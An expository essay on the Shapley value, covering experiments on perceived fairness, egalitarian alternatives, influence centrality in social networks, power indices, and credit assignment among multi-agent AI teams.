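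In the second experiment, d'Eon and Larson designed games in which individual earnings give a misleading impression of the Shapley values. In one game, Alice and Bob can each earn 10 alone, and Charlie can earn nothing alone. Alice and Bob can earn 30 together, Alice and Charlie 40, and Bob and Charlie 10. The table shows what each player adds.

| Player | Adds alone | Adds to one other player | Adds to both others | Shapley value |
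|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 10 | 20 to Bob, 40 to Charlie | 50 | 30 |
| Bob | 10 | 20 to Alice, 10 to Charlie | 20 | 15 |
| Charlie | 0 | 30 to Alice, 0 to Bob | 30 | 15 |

Charlie earns nothing alone but makes up for it by being a better partner for Alice than Bob is. But in this game and five similar ones, most answers lay between an equal split of 20 each and a split that gave Alice and Bob 30 each and Charlie nothing. People treated Bob like Alice, and those who divided the gold unequally usually gave Charlie the least. In four of the six games, nobody chose the Shapley values.

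*The Effects of Single-Player Coalitions on Reward Divisions in Cooperative Games*, an earlier version of the study, by d'Eon, Larson and Law, gives a way to see what people attended to. We start from equal shares, then make one adjustment for what individuals can earn and another for what pairs can earn. For the game above, the adjustments are as follows.

| | Alice | Bob | Charlie |
|---|---|---|---|
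| Equal share | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Adjustment for individual earnings | +1.7 | +1.7 | −3.3 |
| Adjustment for pairs' earnings | +8.3 | −6.7 | −1.7 |
| Shapley value | 30 | 15 | 15 |

The typical unequal answer took gold from Charlie and split it equally between Alice and Bob. The first adjustment shifts gold in the same direction, but someone who chose 30, 30, 0 shifted six times as much. In almost every game of the second experiment, the main direction of people's answers was consistent with the adjustment for individual earnings.

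This explains much of the disagreement between the two studies. In de Clippel and Rozen's games, nobody could earn anything alone, so the first adjustment was zero for everyone. Anyone who departed from equal shares by giving more to those who did well in pairs also moved towards the Shapley value. Their experiment could not show what people do when individual earnings favour one person and pairs' earnings favour another. In d'Eon and colleagues' first experiment, the two never conflicted, and again most answers were close to the line between equal division and the Shapley value.

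The participants and the story may also have affected the results. One worker remarked that people who play such video games together usually split their loot evenly, which could explain why so many workers chose equal division, but not why the others favoured Bob over Charlie.

d'Eon and Larson also found stronger evidence against the axioms. In four games with a null player, only 11% of answers gave that player nothing. Many gave 5, 10 or 15 gold pieces, less than an equal share.

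The test of additivity used three games that differ only in what each person can earn alone. Alice, Bob and Charlie can earn 20, 5 and 5 in the first, 25, 10 and 10 in the second, and 30, 15 and 15 in the third. Everyone's earnings rise by the same amount from one game to the next and the total to divide stays at 60, so under additivity and symmetry the division should not change. But across these games and three similar ones, only 58% of comparisons gave matching divisions, and most of the matches came from people who always divided equally. Perhaps some people thought in proportions, since Alice can earn four times as much as Bob in the first game but only twice as much in the third.

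An exact match is a demanding test, and most of the people who divided unequally in de Clippel and Rozen's study also failed it. The evidence against additivity is therefore weaker than the evidence against the null player axiom, but it doesn't rest on exact matches alone. The amounts given to two of the three players also changed significantly across the first three games.

### Rules that give something to everyone

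Theorists had proposed rules that share more equally than the Shapley value long before these experiments. In 1996 Reinoud Joosten introduced the egalitarian Shapley values, which have the same form as the mixtures above:

share of i = w × φᵢ + (1 − w) × v(N)/n

Here φᵢ is i's Shapley value, v(N)/n is an equal share of the total, and w is a number from 0 to 1. If w is 1/2, A gets 50 cents in the glove market, and B and C get 25 cents each. *Reconciling marginalism with egalitarianism* (Ju, van den Brink and Funaki, 2013) presents these rules as a compromise between paying people for their marginal contributions and paying everyone the same.

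The compromise can also be derived from axioms. *Null Player Neutrality in TU-Games* (Gonçalves-Dosantos, Martínez and Sánchez-Soriano, 2026) replaces the null player axiom with a weaker condition. Roughly, a null player's share may depend on how much the whole group makes, but not on how the others make it. Together with efficiency, symmetry and a slightly stronger form of additivity, this condition allows exactly the rules given by the formula above, except that w can be any number.

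Some of these rules are hard to defend. Suppose two people make 60 and a third adds nothing. If w is 1.3, the third person has to pay the others a total of 6. If w is −0.3, the third person gets 26 and the two who made the money get 17 each. We need one further principle to keep w between 0 and 1, and another to choose a value in that range.

*A Solidarity Value for n-Person Transferable Utility Games* (Nowak and Radzik, 1994) proposes the solidarity value, a rule with no adjustable parameter. It uses the same weights as the Shapley value, but replaces a player's own marginal contribution to a group with the average marginal contribution of all the group's members, including that player, so players who contribute more than average support weaker partners.

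When two people make 60 together and a third (the null player) adds nothing, the average contribution in the full group is (60 + 60 + 0)/3 = 40. That group has a weight of 1/3, so each person gets 13.3 from it. The null player gets nothing more. The other two each get another 10 from their two-person group, where the average contribution is 60 and the weight is 1/6, for a total of 23.3 each.

The solidarity value comes close to what people chose when they divided real money. They gave the null player an average of $11.34 in the quiz version and $13.00 in the random version. For any three people who can earn nothing alone, the solidarity value is the egalitarian Shapley value with w equal to 1/3, and the estimated weight was 0.37 in both of those versions. The solidarity value fits much less well in the musicians' version, where the estimated weight was 0.61.

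It also fails in the game with Alice, Bob and Charlie, where it gives them 23.6, 18.6 and 17.8. That puts Bob ahead of Charlie, as people did, but doesn't treat Bob like Alice. d'Eon and Larson tried a larger family of rules that can weight individual and pair earnings separately, and chose the best weights for each participant. Even allowing a total error of 10 gold pieces in each game, they could fit only 40% of participants, and most of those had divided everything equally.

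### Can an explanation make the shares seem fair?

People might like the Shapley value better if they understood it. Nizri, Azaria and Hazon, in *Improving the Perception of Fairness in Shapley-Based Allocations*, note that the shares in the glove market may seem unfair, because A gets four times as much as each of the others even though A's glove is also worthless by itself. They wrote a program that breaks any game into the simple games used in Shapley's proof, explains who should get what in each one and adds up the results.

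In their main experiment, 630 Mechanical Turk workers rated the fairness of Shapley shares in six games, from 1 (strongly disagree that the shares are fair) to 7 (strongly agree), with 4 as neutral. With the full explanation, which broke up the game and added text, the average rating was 5.32. Ratings were not significantly lower without the text, so breaking up the game seems to have helped more than the text did. A shorter paper, *Explainable Shapley-Based Allocation (Student Abstract)* (Nizri, Hazon and Azaria, 2022), reports an average of 5.3 with the program's explanation and 4.4 with a general statement of the Shapley value's benefits.

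Even the lower rating is slightly above neutral, so people may accept shares they would not have chosen. In a preliminary test, Nizri and colleagues showed participants two simple games with null players. Participants rated divisions that left the null players with nothing about 5.8 on average. The only other divisions in this test gave the null players everything, so we can't tell from the ratings whether people would have preferred to give them a small share.

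Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, found in an experiment with 4,250 participants that giving reasons can also make public decisions seem fairer. General goodwill towards explanations can't account for the whole effect that Nizri and colleagues found, because the general statement also gave reasons and did worse. But their program gives people the statements that a null player should get nothing and that fair shares in simple games add up to fair shares in the whole game, and anyone who accepts both has accepted most of Shapley's axioms.

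A fairer test would include an equally careful explanation of a rival rule. The same simple games could be used to explain any egalitarian Shapley value, because these rules also satisfy additivity. The program would only have to give the null players in each simple game a small share, with the explanation that everyone in the group deserves something.

### Does popular disagreement count?

These judgments matter partly because people have to live with the rules that divide their earnings. In *The Fairness Fair*, Hosseini (2023) argues that fair solutions should take account of how people perceive outcomes, as well as satisfy axioms. De Clippel and Rozen give a practical reason, which is that a musician who resents an unfair offer may refuse to join the others or put in little effort. The trio might then earn less than $900, so the worths used to calculate the shares would no longer be right.

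Someone who thinks a null player should get something rejects one of the proof's premises, and so has no reason from the proof to accept its conclusion. Defenders of the Shapley value can still argue for the null player axiom, but they can't assume that everyone already accepts it.

A majority can be wrong about fairness. Even if most people in a town approved of paying women less than men for identical work, it would still be unfair. *Fairness and Fair Division* (2022) argues that theories of fair division in philosophy and economics support an objective conception of fairness. If fairness is objective, a survey can't settle what is fair. A good set of axioms might show people that their judgments are inconsistent and give them a reason to change their minds.

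Some of the disagreement with the Shapley value may come from oversights that people would want to correct. Participants who gave Charlie the least may not have noticed that Charlie adds more to Alice than Bob does. If they changed their answers once someone pointed this out, their first answers would be poor evidence about fairness. d'Eon and Larson didn't test whether they would. But some participants may have had a reason for their answers, such as thinking that Bob has a special claim to the 10 gold pieces he could earn alone.

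The small shares for null players are harder to dismiss as mistakes. If two people can make $60 together and any group missing either of them makes nothing, it is easy to see that the third person adds nothing. Someone who gives that person $10 has probably noticed this, because $10 is less than an equal share, but still thinks the person should get something. Explaining marginal contributions again would not address that view.

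### What the value rewards

The Shapley value gives people more when they are harder to replace. If C leaves the glove market, A's share falls from 2/3 to 1/2 and B's rises from 1/6 to 1/2, although neither has worked harder or made a different choice. Someone who thinks rewards should depend on effort would see no reason for this change. Someone who thinks money should go to those who need it most would want to know whether A or B is poorer, and v does not include that information.

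Gonçalves-Dosantos and colleagues make a similar objection to the null player axiom. They note that, in John Rawls's view of justice, the claims of the worst-off should not depend on how much they produce. Applied to a whole country, the axiom would justify denying unemployed people any share of the national income. A defender could reply that the axiom is meant for dividing the proceeds of a joint project, and that the state should help people in need through taxes. This reply is reasonable, but it means the Shapley value covers only one part of fairness.

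The experiments don't show that ordinary people prefer to reward effort. De Clippel and Rozen found that people dividing money gave almost the same weight to the Shapley value whether the recipients had earned their goods in a quiz or received them at random. Perhaps people are willing to reward useful contributions that come from luck. But those dividing the money could not see how hard the quiz was or how well anyone had done, so they may have treated the quiz results as luck too.

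The philosopher John Broome holds that fairness means satisfying people's claims in proportion to their strength. This supports the Shapley value only if a person's average marginal contribution measures the strength of their claim. It may do so among business partners who agreed in advance to pay each other for what they add. That is much less plausible when an experimenter hands out shoes at random, since the person who happens to get the only right shoe would have a claim four times as strong as anyone else's.

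## Influence that spreads through a network

In the glove market, any of the three traders can deal with any other, but real people often have to know each other first, or know someone who can introduce them. *Game-theoretic Network Centrality* (Tarkowski, Michalak and colleagues, 2018) reviews two ways of adding such connections to a coalitional game. Some researchers use the network to determine which groups can cooperate, and then divide what the groups earn. Others use it to determine what a group is worth, for example by how many people it could reach, and then rank people by their importance.

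### Links that limit who can cooperate

*Graphs and Cooperation in Games* (Myerson, 1977) adapted the Shapley value to people who can cooperate only through links. If some members of a group have no chain of links to the others within the group, the group splits into separate parts, and its worth is the sum of what the parts can make. The Myerson value is the Shapley value calculated from these new worths.

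Suppose A, who owns the scarce glove, is linked to B, and B is linked to C, but A and C are not linked. A and C can no longer make a dollar as a pair. C now adds nothing to any group, so C gets nothing and A and B get half a dollar each. With all the links in place, A got 2/3 of a dollar and B and C got 1/6 each. Without the link between them, A and C each lose 1/6, and B gains 1/3.

A and C lose the same amount because the Myerson value satisfies a condition called fairness, under which adding or removing a link changes the payoffs of the two people it joins by the same amount. Myerson derived his value from this condition and component efficiency, under which people connected by a chain of links share everything they can make together. *A Characterization of Egalitarian and Proportional Sharing Principles* (2025) states both conditions. Only the Myerson value satisfies both.

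These conditions are enough to calculate the shares in an example from *Allocation Rules for Network Games* (Jackson, 2003). Any two linked players can make a dollar, and three players together still make only a dollar. Player 2 is linked to players 1 and 3, who are not linked to each other. If player 2 had only one link, the two players it joined would get half a dollar each. Let x be player 2's share with both links. Adding the link to player 3 raises player 2's share by x − 1/2, so by fairness it must raise player 3's share from zero to x − 1/2. By the same reasoning, player 1 also gets x − 1/2. The three shares sum to a dollar, so x + 2(x − 1/2) = 1. Player 2 therefore gets 2/3 of a dollar, and the others get 1/6 each.

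Jackson objects that this treats the network as permanent. Players 1 and 3 could form a link and make the dollar without player 2, and any of the three could have been in the middle. If people can still change their links, he thinks equal shares are more natural. Player 2 gets 2/3 whether or not the others could take the middle position.

This is a serious problem for anyone who uses the Myerson value as a forecast. *Bargaining in Networks and the Myerson Value* gives a bargaining procedure that leads to this value, but only for networks without loops and games in which people always add more to larger groups. Neither example above qualifies. In *Conference Structures and Fair Allocation Rules* (1980), Myerson himself studies how payoffs "ought to depend" on who meets whom, and does not try to describe what happens in the meetings.

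### Groups that are worth as many people as they reach

To study persuasion, researchers usually define a group's worth as its influence spread, the expected number of people who adopt something, such as an app or a rumour, when that group starts it. This number includes the starters.

Calculating the spread requires a model of how adoption passes from person to person. *Fast and Scalable Influence Estimation in the Independent Cascade Model* (2026) uses the independent cascade model because it is simple, flexible and widely used. In this model, adoption spreads in rounds.

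1. The starters adopt.
2. Each new adopter gets one chance to persuade each contact who has not yet adopted. Every link has its own probability of success, and the attempts are independent.
3. The people who adopted in that round then get one chance with each of their own contacts.
4. The process ends when a round produces no new adopters. Nobody ever gives up what they have adopted.

Exact calculation is impractical in large networks, so researchers usually simulate the process many times and take the average.

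### Two rankings of the same three people

*Interplay between Social Influence and Network Centrality* (Chen and Teng, 2016) compares two scores based on this spread. A person's single-node influence is the spread when that person starts alone. A person's Shapley centrality is their Shapley value in the game where each group is worth its influence spread.

In their example, u persuades v and w with probability 1/2 each, and v and w each persuade u with probability p. There is no link between v and w. If u starts alone, the expected spread is 1 + 1/2 + 1/2 = 2. If v starts alone, it is 1 + p + p/2 = 1 + 1.5p, because v can reach w only through u.

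For the Shapley centrality of u, we average what u adds by starting first, second or third:

φᵤ = (1/3) × 2 + (1/3) × (2.5 − 1 − 1.5p) + (1/3) × (1 − p)² = (4.5 − 3.5p + p²)/3

The middle term is the spread from u and v together, 2.5, minus the spread from v alone. In the last term, v and w have already started, so u can add only itself, and only if neither of them would have persuaded u. The three people's scores sum to 3. The table shows what each person adds when p is 0.6.

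| Person | Starting alone | Joining one other starter | Joining both others | Shapley centrality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u | 2.00 | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.92 |
| v | 1.90 | 0.50 if u, 0.94 if w | 0.50 | 1.04 |
| w | 1.90 | 0.50 if u, 0.94 if v | 0.50 | 1.04 |

The node u has the highest single-node influence but the lowest Shapley centrality, and the two rankings disagree for every p between 1/2 and 2/3. Its Shapley centrality is low because u is easy to persuade. Once v or w has started, u would probably adopt anyway, so having u start as well adds little.

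Chen and Teng prove that single-node influence and Shapley centrality differ in how they credit the people on a randomly generated list. To make the list, one picks a person at random, decides by chance which attempts at persuasion would succeed, and lists everyone who could have made that person adopt by starting alone, including the person. Single-node influence gives everyone on the list full credit, while Shapley centrality divides one unit of credit equally among them. When p is 0.6, u gets 0.5 for v's adoption under single-node influence but only 0.2 under Shapley centrality, because u shares the credit with v and often with w.

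Like Laver's shared credit for bringing down a coalition, this is a sensible way to divide a payment. But w's ability to start the same chain does not reduce u's ability to persuade v.

The effect is more obvious if we add a hermit who knows nobody. The hermit always adds exactly one person, so their Shapley centrality is 1, and the other scores do not change. The hermit outranks u, who persuades one other person on average. In an example from Chen and Teng, a group of ten people and a separate group of three are each certain to persuade everyone in their own group. Single-node influence is 10 for each person in the larger group and 3 for each in the smaller one, but everybody's Shapley centrality is 1. The same happens whenever the two people in each pair are as likely to persuade each other in one direction as in the other, so someone with a thousand contacts scores no higher than someone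 with one.

Chen and Teng reply that influence is rarely equal in both directions. That is true, but a measure of influence should still give sensible answers when influence is equal. Their better reply is that Shapley centrality measures how hard a person is to replace, which explains what the score is useful for.

Single-node influence has a flaw of its own, because it misses influence that people have only jointly. Suppose two people can persuade a third only if both of them start. Each of the three has a single-node influence of 1, including the third person, who can't persuade anyone. Shapley centrality at least ranks the two persuaders higher, giving them 7/6 each and the third person 2/3.

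### Which question each score answers

Chen and Teng prove that each score is the only one that satisfies its own list of axioms. Both lists require, for example, that if we are unsure which of several processes is at work, a person's score is the average of their scores under each. The list for Shapley centrality also requires the scores to sum to the number of people in the network, while the list for single-node influence instead requires a score of 1 for anyone who can persuade nobody else.

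Both scores therefore have a uniqueness proof, so we cannot use the proofs to decide which one measures influence. *A Systematic Framework and Characterization of Influence-Based Network Centrality* proves uniqueness for a whole family of scores. It separates "principle axioms", which every good score should satisfy, from "choice axioms", which pick out a particular one. Requiring the scores to sum to the population is a choice, and it is natural only if we want to divide something up.

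In a simpler case, two influencers are each certain to reach the same 1,000 followers and nobody else. Either could reach all 1,000 alone, so the campaign would lose nobody if one withdrew. Counting only followers, each has a Shapley value of 500. Tarkowski and colleagues explain that we can get all of these numbers by measuring what a person adds to groups of others and giving different weights to groups of different sizes. With all the weight on the empty group, the score is what the person can achieve alone. With all the weight on the group of everyone else, it is what would be lost if that person left. A company that wants to hire one influencer needs the first score, which is 1,000 here, while one that has hired both and wants to save money needs the second, which is zero. The Shapley value of 500 is useful for splitting a fee between them.

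In *Efficient Shapley-Based Influence Attribution in Social Networks*, Shen, Gilad and Roy (2026) propose the Shapley value for this last purpose. They take the starters as given and count only the other people who adopt. In one test they used a Twitter network of 475 accounts, mostly belonging to members of the US Congress, and chose the ten with the most outgoing links as starters. Steve Scalise had the highest Shapley value, 1.04, with 89 links. Nancy Pelosi had 210 links and a value of 1.00. Chuck Schumer had more links than Scalise but a value of only 0.38, because other starters could reach most of the same people. The ten values sum to the starters' total expected influence, which is only about six of the other 465 accounts.

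### Tests on real networks

In most of the networks Chen and Teng studied, similar people ranked highest by Shapley centrality and by single-node influence. Among 679 data-mining researchers, the top ten were largely the same, though under one set of probabilities Christos Faloutsos ranked third by Shapley centrality and outside the top ten by single-node influence.

The scores differed sharply in a network of about 650,000 computer scientists. The person with the highest Shapley centrality ranked only about 68,000th by single-node influence. Starting alone, that person would reach 77,000 people, while the person with the highest single-node influence would reach 95,000. Single-node influence is therefore the better choice for a campaign with one starter in this network. The difference between the two rankings' reach disappeared by the fourth starter.

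On Flixster, a film-rating site, starting from the people with the highest Shapley centralities reached 8.3% more people on average than starting from those with the highest single-node influence. People with high single-node influence can have overlapping audiences, and Shapley centrality partly accounts for this overlap. But on some networks, a method designed to choose the best group did better than both scores.

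Zigliotto (2025), in *Past-aware game-theoretic centrality*, explains that the Shapley value is poorly suited to choosing a group one person at a time because it averages over groups of every size, even when we have already chosen some members and know how many more we want. He instead averages what a candidate would add to groups of the final size that contain everyone chosen so far. This helped most when people adopted only after several of their contacts had.

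In all these tests, the networks were real but the spread was simulated. Chen and Teng ran the cascade model 10,000 times for each set of starters. Shen and colleagues tested their method's accuracy by comparing its results with a more precise calculation from the same model. These tests can show that a score predicts what the model will do, but not that it predicts what people will do.

### What the cascade model takes for granted

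The model needs a probability for every link, but Spaeh, Haris and colleagues (2026) note in *Efficient Algorithms for Influence Maximization in General Models and Observed Cascades* that these probabilities are often unknown or hard to estimate. A common solution is to set them by a rule. For example, if you have 20 contacts, each gets a 1/20 chance of persuading you. When Chen and Teng instead used probabilities learned from the researchers' topics, the rankings differed much more from a simple count of coauthors.

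Social media data alone don't solve this problem. Di Marco, Cinelli and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior*, point out that if Joe retweets Ann, and Kim then retweets the post from Joe, Twitter's data show both as retweeting Ann. To reconstruct the path, the researchers assume that each person retweets from the account they follow that retweeted the post most recently.

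They used such paths to study accounts that seemed to act together during the 2019 British election, and found that these accounts had little influence. They then studied state-backed campaigns in other countries with the cascade model, giving every link the same probability. In the model, several campaigns spread content at least as far as the best-connected accounts in the same network. Di Marco and colleagues also reconstructed paths for these campaigns and got consistent results. This agreement supports the method, but it is weaker evidence of influence, because both calculations start from the same retweets and neither shows what people would have shared without the campaign.

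The model also treats each attempt at persuasion as independent, which Solomon Asch's conformity experiments in the 1950s suggest is wrong. People compared the lengths of lines after hearing Asch's assistants give an obviously wrong answer. They repeated that answer less than 4% of the time with one assistant, about 14% with two, and about 32% with three. If each assistant had an independent 4% chance of success, three would succeed less than 12% of the time.

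Damon Centola found something similar in an online health community in 2010. He placed 1,528 people in networks he had designed, and a behaviour reached 54% of them where people's contacts also knew one another, but only 38% where links were random. Random links normally carry news further, but clustered ones let people hear the same recommendation from several contacts. In the simulations in *Heterogeneous Update Processes Shape Information Cascades in Social Networks* (2025), people who need repeated exposure never adopt at the highest threshold, so the cascade can't grow beyond the share of people who need only one exposure.

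For Shapley centrality, we must also imagine people starting in a random order. Each person is equally likely to come at any place in the order, so on average half of the network has started before them. Chen and Teng tested groups of up to 50 starters in networks of up to 4.8 million people. We can learn little about a campaign with 50 starters from what someone would add to a group of two million. Shen and colleagues avoid this problem by averaging only over the people who have agreed to start.

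It is reasonable to treat adoption as permanent when people hear a piece of news, but not when they take up a habit. In 2008 Nicholas Christakis and James Fowler reported on smoking among 12,067 people whom researchers had followed from 1971 to 2003. Whole groups of connected people seemed to quit at about the same time. A model in which nobody ever stops can't represent this.

Finally, people may respond to the score. Shen and colleagues assume that starters take part honestly and leave manipulation to future work. Suppose one of the two influencers with the same 1,000 followers opens a second account that also reaches all of them. The three starters now each have a value of 333, so the owner of two accounts collects 667 instead of 500. This is the same problem as in the example of Bob and Carol's safe, except that opening an account is much easier than finding someone to play Carol's part.

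### Influence or similarity

Even with a complete record of who adopted what, and when, we might not be able to tell who influenced whom. In 2011 Cosma Shalizi and Andrew Thomas illustrated this with two friends, Ian and Joey. If Joey jumps off a bridge and Ian follows, Joey may have inspired him, they may have become friends because both enjoy taking risks, or the bridge may be collapsing. Shalizi and Thomas showed that if an unobserved trait affects both whom people befriend and what they do, observational data generally can't separate influence from similarity. Christakis and Fowler's data on smokers are an example.

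In 2009 Sinan Aral, Lev Muchnik and Arun Sundararajan studied the adoption of a mobile app in an instant-messaging network of 27.4 million people. They compared people whose friends had adopted the app with similar people whose friends had not. Similarity explained more than half of what had looked like contagion, and simpler methods overestimated influence by 300 to 700%. Setting a cascade model's probabilities with those methods would inflate its estimates of spread. The ranking of people by influence could also be wrong, because the overestimate is probably largest for people whose friends are most like them.

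Experiments can separate the two by changing what people see. In a study published in 2012, Eytan Bakshy and colleagues randomly hid some of the links that Facebook users' friends had shared. People who could see a link were about seven times as likely to share it as people it was hidden from. On the day of the 2010 US congressional elections, Robert Bond and colleagues showed about 60 million Facebook users a message with pictures of friends who had voted. They estimated that the message brought about 60,000 people to the polls directly and another 280,000 through their friends.

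These experiments show that influence through networks is real, but they measure averages over millions of people. Aral and Dylan Walker came closer to measuring individual differences in a 2012 experiment on a Facebook app that reached 1.3 million people. They found that influential people were harder to influence. In such a network the two scores should disagree less than they do about u, since the people who persuade others well would also be hard to influence.

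To test a ranking, we would have to let different people start something and see how far it spreads. Abhijit Banerjee and colleagues did this in Indian villages, in a study published in 2019. They asked residents who was good at spreading news, and gave those people information about vaccination clinics. About a fifth more children were vaccinated each month than in villages where randomly chosen people got the information. None of the studies above tested Shapley centrality this way.

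### One person's sway over another

So far the scores have measured a person's effect on everyone, but we may also want to know whether one person has power over another. Wiese (2012), in *The Shapley-Emerson framework and the power-definition paradox*, tries to answer this by comparing how much each would lose if the other withdrew. The sociologist Richard Emerson had similarly defined A's power over B as B's dependence on A in 1962.

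In the glove market, A and B would each lose the same amount if the other withdrew, even though A seems to have power over B. If B withdraws, A's Shapley value falls from 2/3 to 1/2, and if A withdraws, B's falls from 1/6 to zero, so each loses 1/6. In Wiese's market with one left-hand glove and four right-hand ones, the owner of the scarce glove gets 4/5 and the others get 1/20 each. The left-glove owner and any right-glove owner would each lose 1/20 if the other withdrew. Myerson showed in 1980 that the two losses are equal for any two players in any game. B depends little on A because A already charges so much that B has little to lose.

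Shapley centrality has the same property. Suppose p is 0.6. If v is no longer a possible starter but can still adopt and persuade, the score of u rises from 0.92 to 1.30, an increase of 0.38. If u is no longer a possible starter instead, the score of v rises by the same amount, from 1.04 to 1.42, even though v persuades u more often than u persuades v.

Wiese concludes that to find power over someone, we need to compare their situation with one we consider normal or fair. If the owner of the scarce glove and one buyer ought to split the dollar equally, the owner's 4/5 is 3/10 too much. Wiese puts the buyer's loss at 9/20, the difference between 1/2 and 1/20. That is too high for a buyer who gets the glove, because the 1/20 is an average that includes the three times out of four when someone else buys it. A buyer who pays 4/5 keeps 1/5 and so loses 3/10. Both figures for the loss depend on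 a judgement about what is fair, so neither can serve as a neutral measure of influence.

Another approach compares what people want with what they do. In 1982 Cornelis Hoede and Robert Bakker described a committee whose members start with an inclination to vote yes or no, but may vote differently under one another's influence. Agnieszka Rusinowska and Harrie de Swart later generalized the resulting index. In their version, a member's power is how much more often a motion passes when that member is inclined towards yes than towards no, assuming all combinations of inclinations are equally likely. If nobody influences anyone else, this is the Banzhaf measure.

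In the committee with 50, 49 and 1 votes, suppose again that B always copies A. A motion then passes exactly when A wants it to, so A has a power of 1, and B and C have none. Bovens and Beisbart gave B a power of 1/4 because they asked what would happen if B voted differently. Here, B's power depends on whether the outcome would change if B wanted something different. It would not, because B would still copy A.

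Michel Grabisch and Rusinowska objected that such an index hides who has influenced whom. The values would also be 1, 0 and 0 if A could pass motions alone and nobody listened to anybody. They proposed looking only at cases where two people start with different inclinations, and counting how often one ends up voting with the other. If B always copies A, A's influence over B is 1 and B's over A is 0. If C gives way only when A and B both disagree with C, A's influence over C is 1/2, because B sides with A half the time. Together, A and B have an influence of 1 over C.

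This comes closer than any Shapley value to what we ordinarily mean by one person swaying another, but it requires knowing what people wanted beforehand. Asch knew what his subjects would probably have answered on their own because people who judged the lines alone were almost always right. In a real committee, someone would have to ask members privately before the meeting, and a member who has deferred to the chair for years may sincerely report the chair's opinion as their own.

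## Credit among interacting agents and what counts as absence

Developers can often rerun a task with one software agent missing, whereas a committee cannot repeat a past vote without its chair. They can therefore measure the worth v(S) of each group S, which theorists usually have to assume. They use the resulting Shapley values to explain why a team succeeded, compare its members or reward them during training. But most teams normally work with everyone present, and some cannot run at all without an intermediate agent. Before measuring what a smaller group can do, developers have to decide what, if anything, replaces the missing agents.

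### What stands in for a missing agent

Suppose a planner agent breaks a programming task into steps and a coder agent carries them out. Together they succeed 90% of the time. The simplest way to make an agent absent is to delete it. If neither agent ever succeeds alone, each adds nothing by joining first and 0.9 by joining second, so each has a Shapley value of 0.45.

We could instead replace the agent with a baseline, such as a weaker model or a program that acts at random. Suppose the team succeeds 80% of the time with a weak planner, 30% with a weak coder and 20% when both are weak.

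| Who is present | Success if we delete missing agents | Success if weak models replace them |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0.2 |
| Planner only | 0 | 0.3 |
| Coder only | 0 | 0.8 |
| Both | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| **Planner's Shapley value** | 0.45 | 0.1 |
| **Coder's Shapley value** | 0.45 | 0.6 |

The team and its work are the same in both columns. The values in the last column sum to 0.7 instead of 0.9, because two weak models already succeed 20% of the time and neither agent gets credit for that.

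The last column is the relevant one for a developer who wants to save money by switching to a cheaper planner, because the team would lose exactly 0.1. If the developer had no other planner, removing this one would lose 0.9, which neither column shows as the planner's value.

### When the average is an effect

If we measure an agent's marginal contribution by running the task with and without that agent, the contribution is the effect of an intervention. We can estimate the Shapley value in the same way. Before each trial, we put the agents in a random order. We run the task with only the agents that come before the planner, then run it again with the planner added. The average difference across trials estimates the planner's Shapley value, which is the average causal effect of adding the planner to a group chosen at random this way.

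That average helps predict an agent's effect only if the agent will join groups like those. When we delete missing agents, the planner adds 0 without the coder and 0.9 with it, which averages to 0.45. A developer who always runs both will never see an effect of 0.45, so for them it only divides 0.9 between two agents. When we instead substitute weak agents for missing ones, the planner adds 0.1 whether or not the coder is present, so its Shapley value is also its effect on the full team.

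Adding up Shapley values can mislead even more when several agents leave. Kępczyński and Skibski (2025), in *Union Shapley Value*, imagine that A and B together produce one unit of a good, C and D together produce another, and no other cooperation is possible. Each player has a Shapley value of 1/2, so A and B have the same total as A and C. But removing A and B reduces output by one unit, while removing A and C reduces it by two. They propose a value for groups that is 1/2 for A and B and 1 for A and C. This ranks the pairs correctly, but each figure is half of the full team's loss in output because the group value, like the Shapley value, averages over smaller teams.

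### Whether the others can adapt

The effect of removing an agent also depends on how the others are allowed to respond. If we delete the planner and the coder just waits for instructions, the team always fails, and the planner's Shapley value is 0.45. If we let the coder write its own plan, it might succeed half the time, and the planner's value would fall to 0.2. If we then trained the coder to work alone and it succeeded 80% of the time, the planner's value would be 0.05. The value of 0.45 is relevant to a planner that crashes during a task, and 0.05 to a planner the developer intends to retire.

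Yang, Mallick and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?*, propose Shapley values as training signals for teams of language models. To estimate what a smaller group would have achieved, they replay the original conversation up to a missing agent's first turn. After that, a baseline answers for that agent and the others write new messages. The others can respond to the agent's absence but cannot learn from it.

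Yang and colleagues recognise that a very weak baseline makes specialists look too valuable and a very strong one hides what they contribute. Their suggested baselines include a database agent that always returns an empty table and a small chemistry model in place of a large one. The first tests whether the team needs a database at all, and the second tests whether it needs the larger model.

Two of their guarantees are too strong. The first, that the agents' credits sum to the team's score, holds only if a team made up entirely of baselines scores zero. The second, that an agent gets almost no credit for duplicating another's work, holds for an agent that can only copy. But if either of two agents could do the whole job alone, each gets half the credit, like the two influencers with the same followers.

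They then divide each agent's credit among its messages. A judge, which may be another language model, labels each message as in line with the agent's overall contribution, neutral or contrary to it. If an agent sends one message of each kind, the messages get 5/6, 1/3 and −1/6 of its credit under the strongest adjustment they allow. Nobody reruns the task without a particular message, so these shares depend on the judge's opinion and do not measure what each message caused. The proposal is purely theoretical, with no test of whether the credits match the effects of removing agents or help teams learn.

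Weinberg (2025), in *MACIE*, reports simulated interventions. MACIE is a program for explaining the behaviour of agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which they learn from rewards by trial and error. Its baseline replaces an agent with one that acts at random, as if it had learned nothing. The other agents respond to the change using the behaviour they have already learned. Weinberg tested the program on four simulated tasks with two or three agents each.

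In one task, two agents cross a grid and earn a bonus if both reach their goals. Their Shapley values are 4.87 and 5.33, and Weinberg reports that replacing either agent with a random one lowered the team's score by exactly these amounts. A Shapley value averages this drop with the gain from adding the agent to a random partner, so it can equal the drop only if the agent adds the same amount whether or not its partner is random. In another comparison on the same task, Weinberg gives the effects of replacing the agents as 4.20 and 5.80. Because the two sets of effects conflict, we can't say that the interventions confirm the values.

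A second task has a more basic problem, which is that a reader can't tell whether the agents helped. Three agents have to spread out without colliding, and Weinberg lists negative values for all of them, which should mean that random behaviour would have been better. But in discussing the same task, Weinberg credits the agents with improving on random behaviour by 6.6 to 10.5 points.

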